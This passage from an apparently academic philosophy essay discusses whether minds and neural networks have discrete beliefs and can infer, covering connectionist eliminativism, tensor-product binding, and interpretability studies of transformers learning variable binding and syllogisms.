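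A language of thought doesn't guarantee recombination either. Grzankowski points out that a language could have a compositional grammar in which "Peter" may appear only after the verb, so that "Mary loves Peter" is a sentence but "Peter loves Mary" is not. A defender of the language of thought can add that the inner grammar allows free recombination, but then that extra rule is what explains the recombination. Sentence-like structure also doesn't guarantee that a state is a belief. Even if Maria's language system stored r as an inner sentence, she couldn't use it to reach a conclusion about Chomsky.

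### Self-deception, divided beliefs and animals

Imagine a man who sincerely denies that he drinks too much. He hides bottles, cancels appointments with his doctor and tops up the whisky with water so that his wife won't notice how much has gone. Some state in him carries the information that he drinks too much, and it combines with his beliefs about his wife and his doctor to serve several goals. On the integration test this state looks like a belief, but he can't report it. Stich was willing to call such a state a belief if some mechanism actively blocked the person's access to it, as psychoanalysts suppose, though he had doubts about psychoanalysis. The man also fails to infer that he needs help. If a belief had to be completely integrated, this failure would mean that he doesn't believe he drinks too much, even though that belief best explains why he hides the bottles.

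Divided beliefs pose a different problem, because two conflicting states may both be integrated. Marley-Payne discusses Ben, who hears that the bridge on his way to work is closed. Ben tells anyone who asks that he'll take the long way round, then sets off on the old route. Habit alone wouldn't explain this, because he also brings his dry cleaning to drop off at the cleaner's on the old route, and he changes course if he wants a bagel. The state that guides his driving therefore combines with other information, though not with what he says about the bridge. Lewis's fragments would describe this well, but it remains unclear whether Ben believes that the bridge is open.

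Marley-Payne uses such cases against philosophers who think that people believe only what they would say or consciously judge. One of their arguments is that other states are too poorly integrated to be beliefs. Neil Levy, for example, calls implicit racial biases "patchy endorsements" because they take part in some inferences but not enough to be beliefs. Marley-Payne replies that ordinary beliefs are patchy too. Many people can't think of a four-letter English word ending in E-N-Y, though they can easily spell "deny". This shows that beliefs can be somewhat patchy, but not that they are as patchy as implicit biases. Marley-Payne also accepts Stich's view that unconscious rules of grammar aren't beliefs.

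Animals can have knowledge that is narrow in subject but flexible in use. *Architecture of Higher Thought* (2020) describes a system that quickly estimates how many things there are in a group. It isn't part of any one sense, but it can tell two groups apart only if the ratio between them is large enough. An animal with such a system might represent that 10 is fewer than 20 and that 11 is fewer than 22, but be unable to represent that 10 is fewer than 11, which violates the Generality Constraint. The same animal might still use its estimates to choose the larger pile of food or to avoid the larger group of rivals, a wider range of uses than Evans's rat had for its information.

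Whether these estimates are beliefs depends on what we require of a belief. Dickie (2010), in *The generality of particular thought*, rejects Evans's strong constraint and defends a weaker one, which might allow that the animal has beliefs. Donald Davidson would have denied that it does, since he thought that only creatures with language have propositional attitudes. According to *Davidson on Believers*, his strongest argument links such attitudes to language through a concept of belief. Requiring that concept is different from requiring integration, because an animal could use what it knows in many ways without having any thoughts about beliefs. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, argued that the whole question is moot, because the disagreement is about whether our concept of belief can properly apply to animals, not about what animals are like.

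### Integration as a matter of degree

The natural reply to these cases is that integration comes in degrees. Marley-Payne requires only that a belief combine with "a sufficient number" of others. A stricter rule might leave people with no beliefs. Some psychologists think that the human mind consists largely of specialised systems, and Weiskopf (2010) argues in *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* that such a mind couldn't satisfy the Generality Constraint. If those psychologists are right, it seems more sensible to relax the constraint than to conclude that nobody thinks.

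Stich drew the contrast as a matter of degree, saying that subdoxastic states are largely, not completely, isolated. He also thought that a state represents information to the extent that it resembles the corresponding belief, with no minimum degree of resemblance. There could still be a real difference between beliefs and rules of grammar. If most mental states were either very well integrated or hardly integrated at all, psychologists would have good reason to treat them as two kinds, even if a few fell in between. But *Architecture of Higher Thought* suggests that the mind contains many intermediate systems like the one for estimating number. The more such systems there are, the less useful it is to divide mental states into two kinds.

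Without a sharp line, some questions about belief have no yes-or-no answer. If we say that Ben believes the bridge is open, we correctly predict that he'll bring his dry cleaning, but we wrongly predict what he'll tell a colleague about his journey. We can still explain his driving by citing the state that guides it, but we can't assume that the state will have the other effects we expect of a belief. We also can't measure integration on a single scale, since a state may serve many goals but combine with few premises. The obvious ways to draw a sharp line elsewhere don't work well. If having an inner sentence were enough for belief, Maria would believe any rule of grammar that her language system stored as a sentence. And if believers always had to be able to report their beliefs, the man who waters the whisky would have no belief about how much he drinks.

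## A small network that stores sixteen propositions

To ask whether the man who waters the whisky believes that he drinks too much, we have to pick out one of his mental states and see what it does. This assumes that his mind contains separate states. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks contain no such states. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, nobody has ever believed anything.

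Philosophers call our ordinary way of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires "folk psychology". According to Ramsey and colleagues, it assumes propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are separate, meaningful states, each of which can cause other beliefs and actions. A mind that stored each belief as a single token without sentence-like structure would satisfy this claim, so the argument requires less of a believer than Fodor's does.

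Beliefs seem to be separate because we can lose them one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that this can't be quite right, because someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. But a belief could disappear along with its obvious consequences and leave everything else in place.

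Beliefs also seem to act separately. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau, the detective of the *Pink Panther* films, that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from either belief or from both. We may never find out which, but we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about it. The fact would matter if Clouseau learned that the hotel was open. If he had relied on his belief about the hotel, his confidence should be shaken, at least until he remembered the train.

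### Networks A and B

Most earlier psychological models of memory fitted propositional modularity well. In one popular design, each stored proposition had its own node, with links to the concepts it involved. A programmer could check whether a particular search of the memory had activated the node for "cats have paws", and could delete that node without disturbing anything else.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network that did a similar job without separate nodes. They used three animals and seven properties, and gave each a code of eight digits. Dogs were 11000011, cats 11001100 and fish 11110000. The properties, and what the network learned about them, were as follows:

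| Property | Code | Taught as true of | Taught as false of |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | dogs, cats | |
| paws | 00110011 | dogs, cats | |
| fleas | 00111111 | dogs, cats | fish |
| legs | 00111100 | dogs | fish |
| scales | 00110000 | fish | dogs |
| fins | 00001100 | fish | dogs, cats |
| gills | 00000011 | fish | cats |

That makes ten true propositions and six false ones. "Dogs have fur" becomes the string 11000011 00001111.

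Network A has 16 input units, one for each digit. They feed 4 hidden units, which feed a single output unit. Each hidden unit and the output unit also has a bias, a number it adds to its total input. There are 16 × 4 = 64 weights into the hidden units, 4 weights into the output unit, and 5 biases, for a total of 73 numbers. Ramsey and colleagues set these numbers by backpropagation, a standard training procedure, and stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

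To find which of the 73 numbers store the information that dogs have fur, we can start with those that affect the network's answer. An input unit set to 0 passes nothing on, so its weights have no effect. The code for "dogs have fur" contains eight 1s, and each input unit has 4 weights, so 32 input weights affect the answer. Adding the 4 output weights and 5 biases gives 41 numbers. The answer to "dogs have paws" depends on 41 numbers, 33 of which also affect the answer to "dogs have fur".

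Ramsey and colleagues also tested the network on two propositions left out of its training. It correctly gave a high output for "cats have legs" and a low one for "cats have scales". They mentioned this in reply to critics who thought such networks couldn't generalise at all. But the codes make the task easy. Every property that belongs to dogs or cats has at least four 1s in its code, and every property that belongs to fish has only two. A network could therefore get all sixteen propositions right by checking whether the animal is a fish and whether the property's code has at least four 1s, and the same rule gives the correct answer for both new propositions. Network A may have learned a different rule, but whatever it learned, it can't use one of its answers as a premise for another, the way Anna did when she put her beliefs about rain and umbrellas together.

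Network B has the same design as Network A, but Ramsey and colleagues trained it on a seventeenth proposition as well, "fish have eggs". In the older kind of model, adding this proposition would have meant adding one node. Network B instead differed from Network A throughout, and they thought it senseless to ask which differences represented the new proposition.

### From the networks to the non-existence of beliefs

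The numbers that store the information that dogs have fur in Network A also store information about paws, fleas and fins, so no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur. A large share of these numbers is at work whenever the network produces an answer. Their main argument was that it therefore makes no sense to say that the information about fur helped cause an answer while the information about paws did not. Yet we assume that one of Clouseau's beliefs, about the hotel or the train, can help cause what he concludes while the other does not.

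Ramsey and colleagues added an argument about kinds, which Fodor had suggested to them. In folk psychology, we generalise about everyone who shares a belief. For example, people who think that snow in the mountains delays the train typically expect a late train once they hear that it has snowed there. We thereby treat people who share a belief as a natural group, much as chemists group samples of the same metal. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and we could train any number of others that do so by adding or removing a few propositions. Ramsey and colleagues argued that these networks have nothing in common that we could describe in terms of units, weights and biases, so that to someone who studies networks they are a "chaotically disjunctive set".

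The argument concludes that if human memory is a network of a certain kind, then there are no beliefs. The network must spread each item of information widely, and its hidden units must not stand for anything in particular. It must also be an account of thinking itself, rather than of how the brain implements some other system. Ramsey and colleagues did not argue that human memory is such a network, and thought it too early to tell. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can use the same argument to conclude that human memory is not such a network. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument for this reason.

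The argument works differently for a language model, which is a neural network whatever turns out to be true of people. If the model stored information as Network A does, and beliefs have to be separate states, it would have no beliefs, but that would be no reason to doubt that anyone else has them.

Even if folk psychology is wrong about how memory works, beliefs might still exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets were real, unlike phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought was released in burning. Ramsey and colleagues classed beliefs with phlogiston because they found nothing in their networks that was enough like a belief, though they admitted that such decisions are judgment calls.

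A year later Stich no longer thought the question had a clear answer. In *Do True Believers Exist?* he argues that the answer depends on a theory of reference, an account of when a word picks out something real. Such theories try to capture our intuitions about words, but when most people imagine that nearly everything they thought about a thing is false, they have no clear intuition about whether the word for it still refers to anything. If so, a science of memory could show that much of what we say about beliefs is mistaken without settling whether there are any. This seems right, and it makes the causal argument more interesting than the headline conclusion, because whether there is a fact about what Clouseau relied on matters however we use the word "belief".

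### Looking for the belief elsewhere in the network

Critics objected that Network A was a toy that might not scale from sixteen propositions to hundreds of thousands. They also objected that it doesn't learn the way people do. Henry can remember where the keys are after hearing it once, but Network A would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues replied that their claim holds whether or not the critics are right. If such networks are poor models of memory, then the "if" part of the claim is false, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true.

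The logic is fine, but the conditional is worth knowing only if a network of this kind could do what human memory does, including drawing conclusions from several premises. Network A never draws such conclusions, so Clouseau's question doesn't arise for it. A network that could reason as Clouseau does would have to combine information about hotels, trains and butlers, and it might need to keep the pieces separable to do so.

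Other critics proposed that the belief lies in the activations. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on the values (21, 75, 73, 12), and each of the other propositions produces its own pattern. But a pattern lasts only while the network is processing that input, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. The network also has only one pattern at a time, while people have many beliefs at once.

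Perhaps the belief is a disposition to produce the pattern. Network A is disposed to produce (21, 75, 73, 12) even when it is processing something else, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last long enough to be beliefs, but objected that these dispositions aren't separate, because the same weights produce all of them. We therefore can't say that a disposition concerning the train played a role in an inference while one concerning the hotel did not.

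Egan questions the assumption that stored and active beliefs must be the same sort of thing. Like Chalmers, she suggests looking for stored beliefs in the weights and active ones in the current activations. This seems better than either proposal on its own. Clouseau had both beliefs in memory, and we want to know which became active. Activations are a sensible place to look for that, and it doesn't matter that they don't last.

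Ramsey and colleagues took most seriously the objection that a network might have a hidden order, like that of a word processor's files in memory. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that a casual inspection would never reveal where the sentence is, but someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence without changing the rest of the text. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such an order in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find it.

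### Does common sense say how beliefs are stored?

Egan agrees that beliefs are internal causes of what people do, but she denies that each belief needs its own part of the system. Information stored across many weights is a cause if it has effects, and Ramsey and colleagues never showed that it has none. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists can call the cause of the disease even if the molecules that make it up have no special place in biochemical theory.

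The example is unfortunate, since biochemists traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin in the 1950s. A gramophone record illustrates the point better. One groove carries both the singer and the drummer, and no stretch of it is reserved for either. If a baby sleeps through the singing but wakes when the drums come in, it still makes sense to say that the drums, not the singing, woke her.

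Egan's view, which she calls minimalism, is that people who explain actions by beliefs assume that beliefs have typical causes and effects, but assume nothing about how a mind stores them. Part of her evidence is that children use the concepts of belief and desire competently by the age of six or seven, yet show no sign of having an opinion about whether the causes of behaviour are spread out or stored in one place. On this view, folk psychology could still be false. It would be false if most "people" were robots that Martians steered by remote control, because their behaviour would not come from beliefs of their own. But finding out that the brain is a distributed network would not refute folk psychology.

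Egan is probably right about what people assume, but this doesn't fully answer the question about Clouseau. Something in him must have differed depending on whether he relied on his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel, though the difference needn't be in one place. Minimalism allows for such a difference but doesn't show that a network like Network A could contain it.

Dennett would look for beliefs in the whole pattern of someone's behaviour. In *Real Patterns*, he compares them to centres of gravity, which are useful and in a sense real, though nobody expects to find one by taking an object apart. The centre of gravity of a ring, for example, is in the hole. In *Two Contrasts* (1991), he accepts that science could in principle overturn parts of folk psychology, though he expects it to last. On his view, almost nothing we might learn about weights could show that there are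 no beliefs. Egan objects that views of this kind don't fit the way people talk. We say that a woman quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health, and "because" seems to mean what it does when we say that a fire started because the wiring was overloaded. If beliefs are only patterns in behaviour, it is also unclear what would make it true that Clouseau relied on his belief about the train, when either belief would have led him to say the same thing.

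### Separate effects from shared weights

Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, proposed that a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. This test doesn't require finding a separate part for each belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. She wouldn't have called if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have called whether or not she believed that cats have fur. We could apply the same test to a network whose weights all store many propositions.

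Stich replied that Clark's test fails when a person has two sufficient reasons for a conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. If he hadn't had it, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test then wrongly implies that the belief about the train wasn't a cause. Such cases are common, because people often have more than one good reason for a conclusion.

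Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel attacked the causal argument directly. In their view, it assumes that when the connections encoding one item are active, everything else that those connections encode must be active too. Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994), present a network as a counterexample. An even simpler case, with just two weights, shows how the assumption can fail. Let a network have two input units and an output unit that adds up the weighted inputs. The input (1, 1) stands for one proposition and (1, −1) for another. If the weights are 2 and 1, the outputs are:

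> First proposition: (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 3
> Second proposition: (1 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = 1

Now change both weights to 1.5:

> First proposition: (1 × 1.5) + (1 × 1.5) = 3
> Second proposition: (1 × 1.5) + (−1 × 1.5) = 0

The response to the second proposition is gone, and the response to the first is unchanged. Both weights help to store both propositions, yet we can erase one proposition and keep the other, because the network stores one in the sum of the weights and the other in the difference between them. So two items can share all their weights and still have separate effects.

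This works so neatly because of the choice of inputs. In Network A, adding the code for "dogs have paws" to the code for "cats have fur" and subtracting the code for "cats have paws" gives the code for "dogs have fur". Any change to the input weights that alters what a hidden unit receives for "dogs have fur" must therefore alter what it receives for at least one of the other three. Ramsey and colleagues may be right that Network A's propositions can't be separated cleanly.

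Network B is less tangled than they supposed. The code for eggs is 11001000, and no other property has a 1 in either of the first two places. We could therefore adjust the eight weights that lead from those two input units until "fish have eggs" came out false, without changing any of the other sixteen answers. So it makes sense to ask where Network B stores some of what it learned about eggs. But this is a weak counterexample to the causal argument, because these weights are separate only in the sense that none of the other sixteen answers depends on them. They also concern eggs in general, and would affect the answer to "cats have eggs" too. A good counterexample needs items that share their weights and still act separately, as the items in the two-weight network do.

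The argument about kinds needs a different reply. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark considers a network that reserves a region of its activation space (all the patterns its hidden units can take on) for situations in which a mouse is eating sesame seeds. If the network's behaviour were as complex as ours, he sees no reason to deny that something in it corresponds to the belief that the mouse is eating sesame seeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on connectionism, Nicholas Shea has similarly argued that clusters of activation patterns carry content, and that we can compare these clusters across networks with different designs. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way to measure such similarities, and their networks developed strongly similar patterns when they learned the same task, even if their structures differed. So networks that store the same information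 may have something in common that we couldn't see by comparing their weights one by one.

However, two people's activation patterns for "grandmother" might differ a great deal because they know different facts about their grandmothers. The likeness between believers would then be a matter of degree. That is awkward for anyone who wants strict laws about belief, but less so if being a belief is itself a matter of degree.

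Clark himself doubts that regions in a single network will match everyday beliefs. He thinks that when we say what someone believes, we describe the skills of a whole system, which may contain many networks that divide up the work in unfamiliar ways. He also discusses a network that tells mines from rocks. It is too limited to have real beliefs about mines, but so is a program with explicit rules and symbols if telling mines from rocks is all it can do. Network A is also too limited, because its information about dogs has only one use, like the information Evans's rat had about the food. It would have no beliefs even if it stored each of its sixteen propositions in a separate place in memory.

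### Finding and changing what a network stores

Ramsey and colleagues challenged their critics to find a hidden order in networks like theirs, and researchers now have tools to look for one. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations, and it can recover information spread across many units. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Ramsey later argued that networks of the kind he had discussed don't contain inner representations at all. Someone who holds that view could accept that a probe works and still say that the information plays no role *as* information in what the network does.

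To answer this, researchers can change the activations in the middle of a computation and see what happens to the output. This also suggests a way round Stich's objection to Clark. If a network has reached Clouseau's conclusion, we could run it again and block the information about the train while keeping the information about the hotel as it was in the first run. If the network hadn't used the information about the hotel in the original inference, it couldn't use it now as a substitute, and it would no longer reach the conclusion. This differs from Clark's test, in which we imagine that Clouseau never had the belief being tested, so he might have used the other belief instead. The experiment works only if we can block the information about the train without damaging the information about the hotel, which may be impossible in a network as tangled as Network A.

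Changing a network's weights tests whether it can lose or gain a single belief, as Henry lost his belief about the keys. Researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the edit also changed where the model places the Colosseum, the model would look more like Network A. If the edit changed only the model's answer to one question, the result would be hard to call a new belief, because a belief about where the tower is should affect many other answers.

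Results like these can't refute the conditional claim, which covers only networks that have no hidden order, but they can show that a particular network does have one. Ramsey and colleagues used two networks with 73 numbers each as their examples. We have to find out by experiment whether a model with billions of weights stores information in the same way.

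## A transformer that learns to follow variables

Ramsey, Stich and Garon asked whether a network can keep its beliefs separate. Two years earlier, Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked how a network could combine the parts of a single thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this regularity "systematicity" and thought it extended to animals. They were prepared to bet, for example, that an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose the reverse. If thoughts have parts, as sentences do, systematicity is easy to explain, because the two thoughts about John and Mary have the same parts. A mind whose thoughts had no parts could be like a tourist who has memorised the foreign phrase for "John loves Mary" but has no idea how to say that Mary loves John.

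A network might have one unit for John as the lover and another for John as the beloved. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that these units would be no more related to each other than to a unit for things with handles. We could train the network on both thoughts, but then it would be systematic only because of what we chose to teach it. Millière and Buckner describe the resulting challenge as a dilemma in which a network either fails to capture systematicity or captures it only by implementing a symbolic system. In the second case, the symbolic system explains the thinking, and the network is just the machinery that runs it.

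### Smolensky's tensor products

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a method for combining parts in a network without storing them side by side. It represents each person and each role as a list of numbers:

> John = (1, 2)
> Mary = (3, 1)
> lover = (1, 1)
> beloved = (1, −1)

To bind John to the role of lover, we multiply each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers. Mathematicians call the result a tensor product. We do the same for Mary and the role of beloved, then add the two results:

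> John as lover: (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)
> Mary as beloved: (3×1, 3×−1, 1×1, 1×−1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)
> John loves Mary: (4, −2, 3, 1)

Swapping the roles gives (4, 2, 3, −1), so the two thoughts have different representations. We can also get the parts back. To find the lover in (4, −2, 3, 1), we multiply each pair of numbers by the numbers for "lover", add up each pair and halve the result:

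> First pair: (4×1 + −2×1) / 2 = 1
> Second pair: (3×1 + 1×1) / 2 = 2

The answer is (1, 2), which is John. Using the numbers for "beloved" instead gives (3, 1), which is Mary. Each of the four numbers combines John and Mary, but the method recovers both exactly because the two roles are at right angles, meaning that (1×1) + (1×−1) = 0. The same procedure works for any other pair of people.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in the same year. They argued that a written sentence contains the word "John", whereas (4, −2, 3, 1) doesn't contain (1, 2), and that a part that isn't there can't cause anything. This seems too strict, as the example of the drums on the gramophone record showed. They also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network *could* be systematic, and that nothing about networks made this likely. This objection is better, and answering it requires evidence about what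 networks learn when nobody designs the binding for them.

### Learning to run small programs

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models, on a task that requires binding. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters). It keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Components called attention heads copy information from the lists of earlier tokens to those of later ones.

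Each program in the task had 17 lines. The first sixteen gave a letter a value, either a digit or another letter, and the last line asked for the value of one letter. A shortened program might look like this:

> b = 8
> k = 5
> q = b
> m = k
> z = q
> #z:

The answer is 8, because z leads to q, q to b, and b to 8. The lines about k and m are distractors. The chains in the experiment were one to four steps long. Wu and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 programs and tested it on 49,000 others.

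For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer should be a digit, and it got about 12 per cent of programs right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because it had found a shortcut, which was to give the digit on the first line or, failing that, the second. This often worked because Wu and colleagues had favoured long chains when generating the programs, and long chains tend to start near the top. At this stage the network was a good example of the first half of the dilemma, since it was right more than half the time without following any variables. By the end of training, its accuracy was above 99.9 per cent, however long the chain was and wherever the answer appeared.

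Wu and colleagues intervened on the network's activations to learn how it found the answers, since high accuracy alone doesn't show this. Suppose we copy the program above but start the copy with b = 3. We run the network on the copy and record its activations. Then we run it on the original, replacing its activations at one layer and one token with the recorded ones. If the answer changes from 8 to 3, that place was carrying the value of b. Wu and colleagues repeated this at many places to trace the value's route through the network.

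When the answer wasn't near the top, the value moved along the chain. In our example it would go from the "8" to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and then to the question at the end. A handful of attention heads in the middle layers carried out most of these steps. One of them took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network was reusing an operation rather than learning each step separately. Fodor's explanation of modus ponens also relied on reusing a single operation.

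Wu and colleagues also found that the network stored letters and digits in separate parts of its activations. Swapping only the digit part between two programs changed the answer as they predicted 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the letter part did so 87 per cent of the time. The network could therefore combine letters and digits freely, and what it did next depended on both.

The mechanism is less tidy than one a programmer would write. The network kept its first-line shortcut. When the answer to a longer chain was on line 1, the earliest layers still moved the digit straight to the end of the program, and the network used the step-by-step method only when the shortcut would fail. On chains of four steps, the interventions could trace the value only through the second step, although the network still answered correctly, so something else must have been helping it. And since each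 step takes roughly a layer, a network with twelve layers couldn't use this method on a chain of fifty steps, which an ordinary program could follow easily.

This partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin's second complaint. Nobody built variable binding into the network, and it learned to bind variables because shortcuts could improve its performance only up to a point. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that it now implements a symbolic system. Perhaps it does, roughly, though we need to know about the network itself to explain the shortcut and the limit on length. But even if they were right, this wouldn't support the argument against networks having beliefs, because a network that implements a symbolic system has sentence-like states.

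### Binding in language models

Wu and colleagues' network had 38 million weights and biases and was trained only on these programs. Language models learn from ordinary text, where they have to keep track of who did what. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies how they do it. Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. It adds a tag, which is a list of numbers, to its activations for Alice and a matching tag to its activations for France. Bob and Thailand get a different pair. To work out where Bob lives, the model can look for the country whose tag matches his.

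According to Wu and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model they examined from two families, and tags from one task worked when transplanted into another. Random lists of numbers did not work as tags, but lists part-way between two working tags often did. Models had trouble telling two tags apart if they were too similar. In a computer program, by contrast, two variables' symbols are either the same or different.

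*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a more recent study of nine models on ten tasks, reports that language models bind items in more than one way. They partly rely on an item's position in the text, which works well near the beginning and the end but becomes unreliable in the middle. So they also use two other methods. If a text says that Ann loves pie and the model has to say what Ann loves, it can use "Ann" to find the item paired with her, or it can follow a pointer to "pie" itself.

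### The syllogism circuit

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a mechanism of inference in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019. They gave it syllogisms to complete:

> All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are …

An answer counted as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B. Some attention heads first pick up the earlier words "All A are B" and push the model towards repeating B, the wrong answer. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and a further head uses this to suppress B. Later heads then carry C to the end of the text, and C ends up more probable than B.

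Kim and colleagues tested this group of heads, or circuit, by replacing the outputs of chosen heads with their averages. The model's performance fell when they replaced the circuit's outputs and recovered fully when they left only the circuit intact. The circuit also worked when the wording changed, such as from "All A are B" to "Each A is B".

With ordinary words in place of letters, the model still needed the circuit. The circuit was also enough for good performance when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans" and "All humans are mortal", but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people" and "All people are blond". Kim and colleagues suspect that in the false cases other heads were bringing in what the model had learned about the world. They checked this by changing the subject term, which shouldn't affect whether the last word is "mortal" or "humans". The change had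 almost no effect with letters, but with words its average effect was about three times the size of the model's original preference for the right answer.

Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* that both people and models judge syllogisms more accurately when the content supports the logic. People can reason despite this interference from world knowledge, so it can't by itself show that a system doesn't reason.

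Kim and colleagues concluded that the circuit doesn't use general, abstract rules of logic. The strongest evidence is the model's performance on other kinds of syllogism. GPT-2 Medium reached 60 per cent accuracy on only four of the fifteen valid forms they tried, and on one form it chose the right word just 4 per cent of the time. But it is a weak model by current standards. Qwen2.5, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, got every syllogism with letters right, and 90 per cent of those with false premises. It too suppressed the repeated term, though at a different point in the text. Even in GPT-2, the circuit depends on detecting that the two Bs are the same, which is one of the operations that Fodor's account of modus ponens requires.

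### Is any of this inference?

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum set a strict standard for what they call a "bare inferential transition". The states at both ends must be built from parts, like sentences. A rule built into the system must take it from one state to the other because of how their parts are arranged, and nothing else may intervene. The transition is "bare" because the thinker doesn't have to notice or endorse it. A built-in rule describes what the system would do if nothing interfered, so a system can have the rule and often break it. Millière and Buckner add that the rule must be a logical one that tends to preserve truth. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, read the standard more loosely and think even a bad formal rule would meet it, such as inferring "p" from "if p, then q" and "q".

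The variable-following network comes close to meeting this standard. It keeps letters and digits separable, and its steps depend on how the program combines them. If we read each line as an equation, the step from "q = b" and "b = 8" to "q = 8" is logically valid. It is less clear whether the network has the rule built in. When the answer is on line 1, we could describe the shortcut as interference with the rule, or as a second rule, with the network using whichever works. The experiments don't settle which description is right. GPT-2's circuit is further from meeting the standard because it handles so few forms of argument.

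Nicholas Shea's standard doesn't require sentence-like states. He asks whether a computation depends on particular contents. A model that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has learned something only about those words, whereas modus ponens works the same way whatever its premises are about. Following variables is clearly independent of content in this sense. The first-line shortcut is too, since it copies whatever digit is on the first line, although Millière and Buckner describe the network's development as a move from content-bound shortcuts to a general mechanism. The shortcut is a poor method because it ignores the chain. So a computation can be as general as Shea requires and still not look much like inference. For that, it should also respond to the relations that make the answer correct, as the network's later method does.

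Cameron Buckner thinks an inference can rest on similarity, without sentences or logic. His example is a group of lions that learned when it is safe to hunt giraffes. A giraffe's kick can be deadly, but a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick properly. A lioness who sees one there judges that the situation is like earlier ones in which the hunt succeeded, and attacks. By this standard the variable-following network makes inferences, and GPT-2 probably does too, even when its knowledge of pilots interferes.

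### Thinkers and rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, reach a negative conclusion without looking at mechanisms. Their argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

Gottlieb and colleagues hold that thinkers are by nature rational, meaning that they respond correctly to their evidence. This requires only that most of a thinker's inferences be correct, which leaves room for the biases that psychologists find in people. They support (2) by arguing that if ChatGPT had beliefs to reason from, these would be about statistical patterns in words, and such beliefs don't support conclusions about the world. Similarly, someone who knows no Chinese but notices that one character usually follows another has no basis for concluding that it will rain tomorrow.

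The variable-following network casts doubt on this defence of (2). Statistics shaped its weights, but it answers a question by correctly using the lines of the program in front of it. Similarly, a child who learns to add from thousands of marked sums doesn't treat the marks as premises. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that the network's conclusions are only about letters and digits, so it doesn't show that a network can reason correctly about anything else. That is fair, but their case then depends on what language models represent, and how the models learned doesn't settle that.

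Gottlieb and colleagues reject (1) instead. A lioness who misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked has still made an inference, and anyone who makes inferences is thinking. So if ChatGPT were irrational, it would be a thinker. Stoljar and Zhang defend (1) by arguing that if someone responded correctly to evidence "in no case at all", it would be better to assume that she isn't a thinker. They seem to be right about that extreme case. If a pupil's answers bore no relation to the questions, her teacher would conclude that she wasn't doing arithmetic at all. But (1) says that a thinker's inferences are *mostly* correct, and a pupil who gets 40 per cent of her sums right is obviously thinking. Their defence therefore covers only systems that are always wrong, and it would be hard to show that ChatGPT is one.

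### Could language models think only by association?

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. In an association, one mental state brings up another directly, without following a rule. Someone who was once sick after eating fish may feel ill whenever she smells it, even after she learns that the fish wasn't to blame. Reasons won't break the link, but repeated harmless meals might, a process that psychologists call extinction. Counterconditioning can also change an association, by attaching something pleasant to what used to be unpleasant, or the reverse. Under the test Gottlieb and colleagues propose, a transition between two mental states is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning, and not reasons, can directly change it.

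They then consider ways of changing what a language model does. Further training on text works like extinction. A model that always continues "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after training on enough sentences in which another word follows "sleep". Training on human ratings works like counterconditioning, because low scores discourage replies such as "that's a stupid question". Adjusting the randomness of the model's output affects all transitions between words at once, rather than targeting a particular one.

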